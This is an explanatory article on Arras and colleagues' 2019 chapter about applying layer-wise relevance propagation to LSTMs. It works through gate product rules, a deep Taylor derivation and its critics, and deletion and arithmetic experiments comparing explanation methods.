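# "Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs" (Arras et al., 2019): relevance propagation for gated recurrent networks

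## The chapter, the LSTM and layer-wise relevance propagation

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps information from earlier elements in memory cells. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, is a book chapter on how to work out how much each element of the sequence contributed to a single output of the network. If an LSTM rates a film review as very negative, for example, the explanation gives each word a number, which is positive if the word supported that rating and negative if it counted against it. These numbers come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that a largely Berlin-based group first built for image classifiers. Most of the chapter deals with operations in LSTMs for which the original method had no rule.

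The chapter fills pages 211 to 238 of *Explainable AI*, volume 11700 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon, Andrea Vedaldi, Lars Kai Hansen and Klaus-Robert Müller edited the volume, and Samek, Montavon and Müller are also among the chapter's eight authors. The first two authors, Arras and Arjona-Medina, contributed equally and come from the two groups whose work the chapter combines.

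Four of the authors worked in Berlin, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute or the Technical University, and had extended LRP to LSTMs two years earlier to explain sentiment predictions. The other four worked at Johannes Kepler University Linz with Sepp Hochreiter, who invented the LSTM with Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. The Linz group wanted to use explanations as a training signal. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) used LRP and similar methods to credit earlier actions with a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode.

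### The LSTM cell

An ordinary recurrent network computes each new output from the current input and its own previous output. To train it, backpropagation carries the error at the end of the sequence back through every time step, and each step multiplies the error by some factor. Over twenty steps, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the error to less than a millionth of its original size, while a factor of 1.5 makes it more than 3,000 times larger. The shrinking is called the vanishing gradient problem, which Hochreiter described in a 1991 thesis. A network with this problem learns from the most recent inputs first, and training often stops at a solution that uses little else.

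The LSTM's remedy is a cell state, a running sum that each time step adds to. Three gates, units with values between 0 and 1, control what enters the sum, how much of the old sum survives and how much of it the rest of the network sees. Arras and colleagues write the cell as six equations:

$$z_t = g(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) \quad \text{(cell input)}$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
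$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \quad \text{(cell state)}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$y_t = o_t \odot h(c_t) \quad \text{(cell output)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at time $t$ and $y_{t-1}$ is the output from the previous step. The network learns the weights $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1; $g$ and $h$ are usually the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The chapter leaves out peephole connections, which link the cell state to the gates in many published LSTMs, because Hochreiter's earlier work had found them useful only for time series.

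With a single memory cell all of these quantities are plain numbers. Take an input $x_t = 1$, a previous output $y_{t-1} = 0.5$ and a previous cell state $c_{t-1} = 0.8$, and choose some weights:

| Unit | Weighted sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cell input $z_t$ | 0.8 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 + 0 = 1 | tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 |
| Input gate $i_t$ | 1.5 · 1 + 1 · 0.5 − 1 = 1 | σ(1) ≈ 0.73 |
| Forget gate $f_t$ | 0.5 · 1 + 1 · 0.5 + 1 = 2 | σ(2) ≈ 0.88 |
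| Output gate $o_t$ | −0.5 · 1 + 1 · 0.5 + 0 = 0 | σ(0) = 0.50 |

The input gate multiplies the cell input by 0.73, which adds about 0.56 to the memory. The forget gate multiplies the old state by 0.88, which leaves about 0.70. The new cell state is their sum, 1.26. Its tanh is 0.85, which the output gate halves to give a cell output of about 0.43.

As the error propagates backwards along the cell state, the forget gate is the only factor on the direct path from $c_t$ to $c_{t-1}$. If the gate stays at 1, the error reaches the earliest time step without any scaling, so the first word of a sentence can count for as much as the last. Arras and colleagues call this uniform credit assignment and consider it a more important advantage of the LSTM than its better-known ability to learn long-term dependencies.

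According to the chapter, the property requires a forget gate at or very near 1, and the argument is simplest for a cell with no input gate, which adds up everything it receives. With the example's forget gate of 0.88, only about 8% of the error would remain after twenty steps. The 1997 cell did not have this weakness because it had no forget gate. Felix Gers and colleagues added one in 2000, and most LSTMs since then have used it. The chapter's remark that LSTMs treat all words of a sentence equally is therefore true of an idealised cell, but true of a trained one only as far as its gates allow.

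Arras and colleagues also introduce the LSTM as the best-performing technique in speech and language, which was already out of date for text in 2019. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024), which Hochreiter co-wrote, dates the end of the LSTM's lead in text generation to 2017, when the Transformer appeared. The same paper lists a series of newer architectures that still use gates, including the state space model Mamba. Any method that divides credit in those networks has to handle the gates.

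### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to show which pixels of an image led a classifier to its decision. LRP starts by giving the output unit for the class of interest a relevance equal to its score, $f(x)$, and the other output units none. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, layer by layer, until all of it reaches the inputs. This takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Arras and colleagues mention, as one of the method's successes, the discovery that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that happened to appear on many horse pictures in a standard dataset.

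Two equations constrain the process. Let $k$ be a unit in the upper layer, $j$ a unit in the layer below, and $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ the relevance that passes from $k$ to $j$. Then

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}.$$

Unit $k$ passes on exactly the relevance it received, by the first equation, and the relevance of unit $j$ is the sum of the relevance reaching it from above, by the second. Together, the equations keep total relevance the same in every layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the score: $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$. This property, called conservation, allows a reader to treat each relevance as a share of the output. The chapter compares it to Kirchhoff's first law, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

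Conservation does not determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues stated that LRP is a set of constraints that many different procedures can meet, and they warned against one that divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The relevances add up to the score, but each has the same sign as the prediction, even when the input counted against it.

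For weighted sums a better rule is to keep the signs and divide in proportion to the contributions themselves. If $a_j$ is the activation of the lower unit and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to $k$, the epsilon rule is

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon_k + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k .$$

The sum in the denominator includes the bias, treated as the weight of an extra unit whose activation is always 1. The stabilizer $\epsilon_k$, a small number with the same sign as the sum, keeps the denominator away from zero.

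In this example, a unit has three inputs and a bias of 0.5, and it has received a relevance of 2 from above. The stabilizer in the last column is far larger than usual so that its effect is visible.

| | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, ε = 0 | Relevance, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Input 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
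| Bias | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Stabilizer | | | | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Without a stabilizer, the three inputs receive 1.75 of the 2 units of relevance. The bias absorbs the other 0.25, which never reaches an input because nothing lies below the bias. With ε = 1, the inputs receive only 1.4. LRP therefore conserves relevance except for what the biases and the stabilizer absorb. With a more usual ε of 0.001, the stabilizer would absorb about 0.0005 here, which is negligible.

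The stabilizer is needed for sums in which large contributions nearly cancel. If input 2 contributes −4.99 instead of −1, the sum falls to 0.01, and without a stabilizer input 1 receives a relevance of 600 and input 2 receives −998. The shares still add up to 2, so conservation holds, but the explanation is useless. An ε of 0.1 reduces input 1's relevance to about 55, but it also absorbs most of the total relevance.

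Activation functions such as tanh need no rule of their own, because each has a single input, which receives all the relevance of the output.

### Products, and the 2017 answer

Unrolled in time, an LSTM that has read ten words is an ordinary network with ten copies of the cell, so LRP can run backwards through it as through any other network. The epsilon rule covers the weighted sums inside the gates and the cell input, as well as the addition in the cell state. In the worked example, the new content contributed 0.56 of the new cell state's 1.26 and the old state contributed 0.70, so they receive 44% and 56% of the relevance.

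But the 0.56 is a product, 0.73 × 0.76, of the input gate and the cell input. Neither factor contributes a separate part of it, as an input does to a sum, because setting either one to zero makes the whole product zero. Conservation doesn't determine how to divide the relevance between them, since it permits any division that adds up to the right total. The choice affects the explanation because the gate is also computed from the input. A word such as "but" might affect the output mainly by closing the forget gate, which erases what the cell stored from earlier words. If gates receive no relevance, the word gets no credit for that effect.

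*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) assigns no relevance to gates. The signal, the unit that the gate multiplies, receives all the relevance of the product: $R_g = 0$ and $R_s = R_p$, where $g$ is the gate, $s$ the signal and $p$ the product. The chapter calls this rule LRP-all. Its justification in 2017 was an intuition about the forward pass, where the gate controls how much of the signal gets through. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layers above. On this view, the product's relevance already reflects the gate's value, so the gate should not receive a separate share.

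The test case was a bidirectional LSTM, which consists of two LSTMs, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards, and a final layer that combines their last outputs. Other researchers had trained it to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and it was right 46.3% of the time. The relevances looked sensible. The "n't" in "do n't waste your money" counted against the class "very negative", while "n't" before a word like "worth" counted in favour of it. Over the whole test set, the words with the highest relevance for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall".

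To check LRP numerically, the group deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, in order of relevance, and measured the network's accuracy. Deleting by LRP relevance changed accuracy more than deleting at random or by squared gradients, the only other explanation method in the comparison. Squared gradients are a weak baseline because they measure how sensitive the output is to a word but are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports a class from one that opposes it. On misclassified sentences, where the task was to find the opposing words, they did worse than random deletion.

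The group also ran the same test on a strict version of LRP that redistributes the biases' share of relevance to the inputs, so that all relevance is conserved. It did very slightly worse than the version that leaves that share with the biases. Small losses of relevance seem to matter little, at least for ranking words.

The experiment did not test the rule for gates itself, since Arras and colleagues tried no other way of dividing relevance between the factors of a product. They also did not derive the rule from any theory or analyse what happens to relevance as it travels back through the cell state, where every time step adds another multiplication by a forget gate. The 2019 chapter was meant to fill these gaps.

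## Rules for passing relevance through gates and memory

Arras and colleagues reduce the six LSTM equations to three kinds of computation, so that each kind needs only one rule:

$$z_s = \sum_j a_j w_{js}, \qquad z_g = \sum_j a_j w_{jg} \quad \text{(linear mappings)}$$
$$a_p = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s) \quad \text{(gated interaction)}$$
$$a_k = a_f \cdot a_{k-1} + a_p \quad \text{(accumulation)}$$

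The subscripts refer to units, where $s$ is the signal, $g$ the gate, $p$ their product, $f$ the forget gate, $k$ the memory cell, and $k-1$ the same cell one step earlier. $z$ now means any weighted sum before its activation function, and $a$ the value after it.

The epsilon rule already handles the sums, but the products still need a rule. Each memory cell has three products per time step: the input gate times the cell input, the forget gate times the old state, and the output gate times the tanh of the new state. On the direct path from the end of a ten-word sentence back to the first word, relevance passes through one output-gate product, nine forget-gate products, and one input-gate product, so the product rule is applied eleven times.

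### Four ways to divide a product

LRP-all, which gives all of a product's relevance to the signal, came from the 2017 sentiment paper. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied LRP to a Chinese–English translation system built from gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They divided a product's relevance in proportion to the values of its factors, a rule the chapter calls LRP-prop. They gave no argument for this rule and judged the results by looking at individual translations. In one, the system had dropped a word and stopped too early, and the relevances indicated that the end-of-sentence marker was the main influence at that step.

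In a 2018 appendix, Arjona-Medina and colleagues listed three options: an equal split (LRP-half); a version of the proportional split, which they preferred; and a logarithmic rule that the chapter does not include. The chapter adds LRP-abs, a variant of LRP-prop that uses absolute values, and cites no earlier source for it.

As an illustration, take a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8, whose product has received a relevance of 1:

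| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate in the example | Signal in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-prop | $\frac{a_g}{a_g + a_s} R_p$ | $\frac{a_s}{a_g + a_s} R_p$ | 9 | −8 |
| LRP-abs | $\frac{\lvert a_g \rvert}{\lvert a_g \rvert + \lvert a_s \rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert a_s \rvert}{\lvert a_g \rvert + \lvert a_s \rvert} R_p$ | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| LRP-half | $0.5\, R_p$ | $0.5\, R_p$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

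All four rules conserve relevance, but LRP-prop splits a relevance of 1 into 9 and −8 because the gate and the signal nearly cancel in its denominator. The network itself multiplies the two values and never adds them, so they don't cancel there. A stabilizer in the denominator reduces the problem. In their film-review test, Arras and colleagues had to raise it to 0.2 for LRP-prop to get numerically stable results, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. At 0.2, the example gives 3 and about −2.67, but the stabilizer absorbs two-thirds of the relevance.

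Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed their rule on the assumption that both factors were positive. They rescaled each factor to between 0 and 1, so that both shares also fell between 0 and 1. A standard LSTM breaks the assumption of positive factors whenever the tanh of the signal is negative.

The rules use activated values, although the chapter's table writes them with $z_g$ and $z_s$, the symbols it uses elsewhere for weighted sums before activation. A companion paper, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019), makes this clear by defining the product as $z_g \cdot z_s$ and the gate as the sigmoid-activated neuron. Using the weighted sums instead would change the results. A gate of 0.9 comes from a weighted sum of about 2.2 and a signal of −0.8 from about −1.1, so LRP-prop would give the gate 2 and the signal −1.

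Ordinary backpropagation cannot replace these rules because it doubles the total relevance at a product of two factors. The derivative of the product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so multiplying each factor by its derivative assigns the whole product to each. A 2018 comparison by Ancona and colleagues used plain gradients at the products, so Arras and colleagues consider its LRP results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

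### The gate as a weight

The 2017 intuition is that the gate has already acted in the forward pass. For example, suppose a sum adds two products that have the same signal, 0.8, but gates of 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the epsilon rule gives them 90% and 10% of the relevance. The gates alone determine this split, even though LRP-all then assigns them no relevance. A weight likewise determines how much an input contributes but receives no relevance of its own in LRP.

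Arjona-Medina and colleagues use this analogy explicitly when they treat the input gate as the weight of the cell input. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) arrives at the same rule by treating the output gate as part of the activation function. The tanh and the gate multiplication then form one function whose only input, the cell state, receives all the relevance, as with any other activation function.

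The analogy between gates and weights is imperfect, because weights stay fixed after training, while the network recomputes its gates for each input. Two sentences can differ mainly in the gate values they produce. Arjona-Medina and colleagues themselves warned that using gates without giving them relevance "may lead to inconsistencies".

### The deep Taylor derivation

For the chapter, Arras and colleagues looked for a firmer basis in deep Taylor decomposition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, had developed this theory because the choice among LRP rules until then was mostly heuristic. It begins with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at some point plus its slopes there times the distance moved. If the point is a root $\tilde{x}$, where the function is zero, the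 slope terms have to account for the function's whole value:

$$f(x) = 0 + \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Each term in the sum is the relevance of one input. Montavon and colleagues prefer a root close to the actual input, because such a root removes the object and leaves the surroundings unchanged. In their illustration, the input is a photograph of a building and the root is the same photograph with the building blurred.

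Finding such a root for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so they expand one unit's relevance at a time, as a function of the units directly below it. This function is usually unknown in a deep network. They replace it with a relevance model, in which a unit's relevance equals its activation times a factor from the layers above. They treat this factor as constant, arguing that it depends only weakly on the units below.

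Arras and colleagues apply this recipe to a gated product. Their relevance model is

$$\hat{R}_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s) \cdot c_p ,$$

where the constant $c_p$ makes the model agree with the actual relevance at the actual values of $z_g$ and $z_s$. A sigmoid never reaches zero, and tanh is zero only at zero, so every root of the model has $z_s = 0$. The nearest one is $(z_g, 0)$, which leaves the gate as it is and removes the signal. The two first-order terms at a root $(\tilde{z}_g, \tilde{z}_s)$ are

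$$R_g = \sigma'(\tilde{z}_g) \cdot \tanh(\tilde{z}_s) \cdot c_p \cdot (z_g - \tilde{z}_g),$$
$$R_s = \sigma(\tilde{z}_g) \cdot \tanh'(\tilde{z}_s) \cdot c_p \cdot (z_s - \tilde{z}_s).$$

At the nearest root, the gate's term vanishes both because the gate's value is unchanged, so $z_g - \tilde{z}_g = 0$, and because $\tanh(0) = 0$. The second reason holds at every root, so the gate would also receive no relevance at a more distant root.

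The signal's term is $\sigma(z_g) \cdot c_p \cdot z_s$, because the slope of tanh at zero is 1. This would be exactly the relevance to distribute if the LSTM replaced tanh with the identity function or the rectifier (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With tanh, the term doesn't match the available relevance. At $z_s = 2$, the linear term uses 2 while tanh(2) is 0.96, so the signal would receive more than twice the available relevance. At $z_s = 0.5$, the excess is about 8%.

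Arras and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. LRP-all avoids it by giving the signal exactly $R_p$, but in a standard LSTM this amount comes from the conservation requirement, and the Taylor expansion supports only a zero share for the gate.

Even that claim depends on expanding in the weighted sums. If we expand in the activated values instead, the product is $a_g \cdot a_s$, which is zero when either factor is zero. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.9, the nearer root is where the gate is zero, and the same calculation there gives all the relevance to the gate. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, but it can get arbitrarily close.

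Arjona-Medina and colleagues derived the proportional rule from a Taylor expansion. They expanded the product $x_1 x_2$ around the point $(a, a)$, which gives the linear terms $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. As $a$ shrinks to zero, the ratio of these terms approaches $x_1 : x_2$, but both terms also shrink to zero, so in the limit they account for none of the product. This is a good reason to prefer the chapter's derivation. The chapter's table lists only LRP-all as having a basis in deep Taylor decomposition. Still, the four Linz authors co-wrote both works, and the two expansion points led to different rules.

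### Objections to the theory

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) mainly criticise this freedom in choosing the root point. For networks of rectifiers, they find that if the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the network's gradient times the difference between the input and the root. With a root at zero, this is Gradient × Input, the basic method the theory was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the relevance one layer further down also depends on how they move. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

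The chapter's root $(z_g, 0)$ changes with the input because its gate coordinate is the gate's actual weighted sum. The objection is weaker than usual within the chapter's relevance model, since every root assigns the gate zero relevance. It still applies fully to earlier choices, such as the coordinates and the relevance model itself.

Sixt and Landgraf also doubt that the factor $c$ is constant. A different input can completely change the output and therefore the amount of relevance, so they accept $c$ as at most locally constant, while the root stays in a region where the network is linear. A rectifier network consists of such regions, but sigmoid and tanh are curved, so an LSTM is not guaranteed to have them.

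The worked LSTM cell from the previous section shows how large the error can be. There the product of input gate and cell input, 0.56, was added to an old state of 0.70, and the cell output was 0.43. If the relevance of the cell equals its output, the product receives a relevance of 0.19, which makes $c_p$ about 0.34. At the root, where the signal is zero, the state is 0.70 and $c_p$ is 0.43. The expansion treats $c_p$ as constant between these two points, but it is more than a quarter larger at the root.

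Smooth activation functions cause another difficulty. According to Sixt and Landgraf, each application of Taylor's theorem to such a function adds another derivative, so a network with $n$ layers produces derivatives of order $n$, whose behavior is unknown. An LSTM unrolled over a long sentence has many layers. The chapter avoids the problem by holding $c_p$ constant at each product, so its derivation applies to one product at a time and doesn't prove a result about the whole network.

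The practical failures that Sixt and Landgraf report concern a different LRP rule, which counts only positive contributions. In 2020, they and a colleague found that explanations under such rules hardly depend on a network's later layers. Arras, Osman and Samek replied in 2022 that the effect might matter only in very deep networks, because the rule had identified the right objects in a test with questions about images. Sixt and Landgraf repeated that setup and found that the explanations for a wrong answer and the right one looked the same. This result does not apply to the LSTM chapter, because the chapter uses the epsilon rule, which keeps the signs of contributions.

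The Berlin group does not seem to have published a reply to the 2022 critique itself. If the critique is right, LRP-all lacks a valid theoretical derivation, but the rule was already used without one in 2017. The critique would not affect the intuition about the forward pass or the experiments that compare the four rules.

### Relevance in the memory cell

The accumulation $a_k = a_f \cdot a_{k-1} + a_p$ combines a sum with a product. Arras and colleagues start at the last time step and write the relevance of the memory cell as its value times a factor, $R_k = a_k \cdot c_k$. The epsilon rule without a stabilizer divides this between the two summands, and LRP-all passes the whole share of $a_f \cdot a_{k-1}$ to the old state:

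$$R_p = a_p \cdot c_k, \qquad R_{k-1} = a_f \cdot a_{k-1} \cdot c_k .$$

The old state's relevance is again its value times a factor, now $a_f \cdot c_k$, so the same step applies one position earlier. After $T$ repetitions,

$$R_{p-T} = c_k \cdot a_{p-T} \cdot \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{f-t} .$$

The relevance of an earlier step is therefore the value it added to the memory, times every later forget gate, times a factor that is the same for all steps. As an example, let three steps add 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5 to an empty cell whose forget gate is always 0.8, and let the final relevance equal the final state:

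| Step | Value added | New cell state | Later forget gates | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.256 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 · 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 · 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.596 | none | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 0.596 |

Each relevance equals what remains of the corresponding value in the final state. The 0.4 from the first step shrinks to 0.256 by the end of the forward pass, and LRP assigns it a relevance of 0.256. Early steps receive less relevance because the forget gate has reduced their values, not because of an error in the explanation.

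Arras and colleagues conclude that only the few most recent steps receive relevance unless the forget gate equals one. This is too strong for gates close to one. After ten steps, a gate of 0.8 leaves 11% of the original value, but a gate of 0.99 leaves 90%. Arjona-Medina and colleagues had already shown that when the gate is exactly one and the values are positive, each step's share of the relevance depends only on the value it added, not on when it added it. The chapter later proposes cells that keep the forget gate at one.

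The formula assumes that the signal depends only on the current input, a simplification that Arras and colleagues state. In a standard LSTM, the cell input also receives the previous cell output, so part of the relevance that reaches a late signal travels on to that output and from there into the earlier cell state. The product of forget gates omits this second route, which can raise or lower an early word's relevance.

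The memory cell also gives a reason to prefer LRP-all that doesn't depend on a Taylor expansion. Suppose the forget gate stays at one for twenty steps, so the first value reaches the end unchanged. LRP-half would still give half of the relevance to the gate at every step, so less than a millionth would reach the first value along this path. The rest would go to the inputs of the forget gates, and so largely to later words whose only effect was to keep the memory unchanged.

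LRP-half also gives a word little credit for erasing memory. When a word such as "but" closes the forget gate, the product of the gate and the old state is close to zero, so the epsilon rule gives it almost no relevance. LRP-half assigns the gate only half of that, so the word gets hardly more credit than it would under LRP-all. LRP-abs has the same problem, as does any rule that only divides the product's relevance between the gate and the old state.

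## Tests on film reviews and on arithmetic

Arras and colleagues compared the four product rules in two experiments, reported in both the chapter and the 2019 companion paper. The first deletes words from film reviews to test whether a method identifies the words that affect the network's prediction. The second uses LSTMs that add or subtract two numbers, a task so simple that the correct relevance of every input is obvious. LRP-all did well in both experiments, while the other three rules did little or no better than chance on the reviews and failed at arithmetic.

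### The rival methods and their cost

Besides LRP, both experiments include the squared gradient (the baseline from 2017), Gradient × Input, and occlusion. Gradient × Input multiplies each input value by the output's derivative with respect to that value and sums the products for each word. Occlusion replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in the class's score or probability.

Murdoch and colleagues proposed contextual decomposition in 2018, specifically for LSTMs. It splits the network's internal state into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that comes from all the others. This split requires linear approximations of the nonlinear activation functions. The word's relevance is what its part adds to the final score.

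LRP and the gradient methods need one forward and one backward pass for a whole sentence. Occlusion and contextual decomposition need a forward pass for every word, so their computation grows with the square of the sentence's length. A twenty-word sentence takes them about 400 time steps, compared with 40 for LRP.

### Removing words from reviews

The review test extends the one from 2017 and uses the same network and the same 1,849 sentences. These are the test sentences of at least ten words in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The network's accuracy is 46.3% on five classes and 82.9% when it only has to tell positive from negative.

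Arras and colleagues computed each word's relevance for the sentence's true class. If the network had classified the sentence correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first, which should lower accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they started with the least relevant words, which should raise it.

The chapter plots the results as curves for up to five deletions. In the companion paper, Arras and colleagues condense the effect of up to three deletions into a single number, on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion by probability-based occlusion scores 100:

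| Method | Most relevant words first | Least relevant words first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (score) | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations for the most relevant words reach 16 points, so the top four methods are effectively tied. The gap between LRP-all and the other product rules is far too large to be noise.

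For the least relevant words, LRP-all scores only half as high as probability-based occlusion. A word can push a sentence out of its true class by raising another class's score, which lowers the true class's probability but not its score. LRP-all explains a single score, so it is fairer to compare it with score-based occlusion, and the two do equally well.

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it computes relevance in almost the same way as the test measures success. LRP-all comes close to it on the most relevant words without deleting any words to compute relevance, and it needs only a fraction of the computation.

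Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, object that deletion leaves broken sentences, so the network may be reacting to the damaged syntax. Arras and colleagues concede that some of their sentences are ungrammatical. They got similar results when they replaced words with zeros, although this input is also unnatural. The objection weakens any claim about exact scores, but every method in the table was tested on broken sentences, so the damaged syntax alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 97 and −3.

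The companion paper also has some evidence on words that modify others. In 213 phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, LRP-all gave the negation an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. In 347 phrases like "very good" that it classified as very positive, the intensifier received 1.1 and the adjective 4.5. Modifiers can therefore receive credit even though LRP-all gives none to the gates, presumably because they also affect the cell input.

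### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Deleting words checks only the order and sign of the relevances. To check the amounts, Arras and colleagues adapted the adding problem, a standard test of memory in recurrent networks. At each step the LSTM receives two values, one of which is always zero. Numbers that it should ignore arrive in one slot, and the two numbers that count arrive in the other, as in this example:

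| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to ignore | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Numbers that count | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The correct output is 1.3 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. A good explanation assigns a relevance of 0.8 to step 2, 0.5 (addition) or −0.5 (subtraction) to step 4, and zero to the other steps. Over many sequences, the relevance of the first number should therefore correlate 100% with its value. For the second number, the correlation should be 100% in addition and −100% in subtraction.

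The LSTM has a single memory cell and 17 parameters. The cell input and each of the three gates have two input weights, one recurrent weight and a bias, and the output layer has one weight. For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 of these models on 10,000 sequences of four to ten steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The mean squared error was below 0.0001, so a typical error was less than 0.01.

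Addition does not depend on word order, or here on number order: the network can ignore one slot and sum up the other. In subtraction, the network has to treat a number differently if another one has already arrived, and it needs its gates to do so. The addition task used positive and negative numbers with absolute values between 0.5 and 1, while the subtraction task used only positive ones. The table gives average correlations in percent, along with the share of all relevance, in absolute terms, that fell on the two steps that count:

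| Method | Addition: first number | Addition: second number | Addition: share | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × Input | >99.9 | >99.9 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | >99.9 | >99.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | >99.9 | >99.9 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
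| LRP-half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Only LRP-all and Gradient × Input pass both tests. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails at subtraction because every training sequence contained two numbers to subtract, so the network was never trained on sequences with just one. No training step had zeros in both slots either, which may be why three-quarters of occlusion's relevance fell on steps that the network should ignore.

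Arras et al. suspect that the gates operate near 0 or 1, where the sigmoid flattens out and contextual decomposition's linear approximation is inaccurate. The method's results also varied widely across the 50 models. For the first number in subtraction, the correlation had a standard deviation of 39 points, compared with 3.5 for LRP-all.

Arras et al. do not explain why the other product rules fail. With LRP-half, the first number has the lower correlation in both tasks. This fits the repeated halving in the memory cell, since the first number's relevance passes through more forget gates. In subtraction, LRP-abs and LRP-prop put about 15% of the relevance on the two steps that determine the answer, which is what an even spread over 13 or 14 steps would give.

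Arras and colleagues call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder tasks. The test's design also suits LRP-all. The original adding problem had a separate marker for each number to be added, which they removed because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. But a marker, like a gate, determines whether a number counts toward the sum, so the test leaves out the inputs for which choosing a product rule is hardest.

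The choice of numbers also matters. A gate is never negative, so it can't represent a negative number or turn 0.5 into −0.5, and the network has to pass the numbers through the cell input. Arras and colleagues report that LRP-all gets worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, and they suspect that the gates then store some of the numbers' values. According to the chapter, the same can happen in the addition task if all the numbers are positive. It gives no figures for either case. The film-review LSTM has 60 hidden units, so the one-cell result is weak evidence that LRP-all assigns the right amounts there.

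### The dispute over gradients through products

Arras and colleagues dismiss an earlier test in which LRP did badly on LSTMs. Ancona and colleagues (2017) had shown in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP with the epsilon rule is Gradient × Input with the derivative of each activation function, $f'(z)$, replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$. LRP can therefore run on standard backpropagation software with a few extra lines of code.

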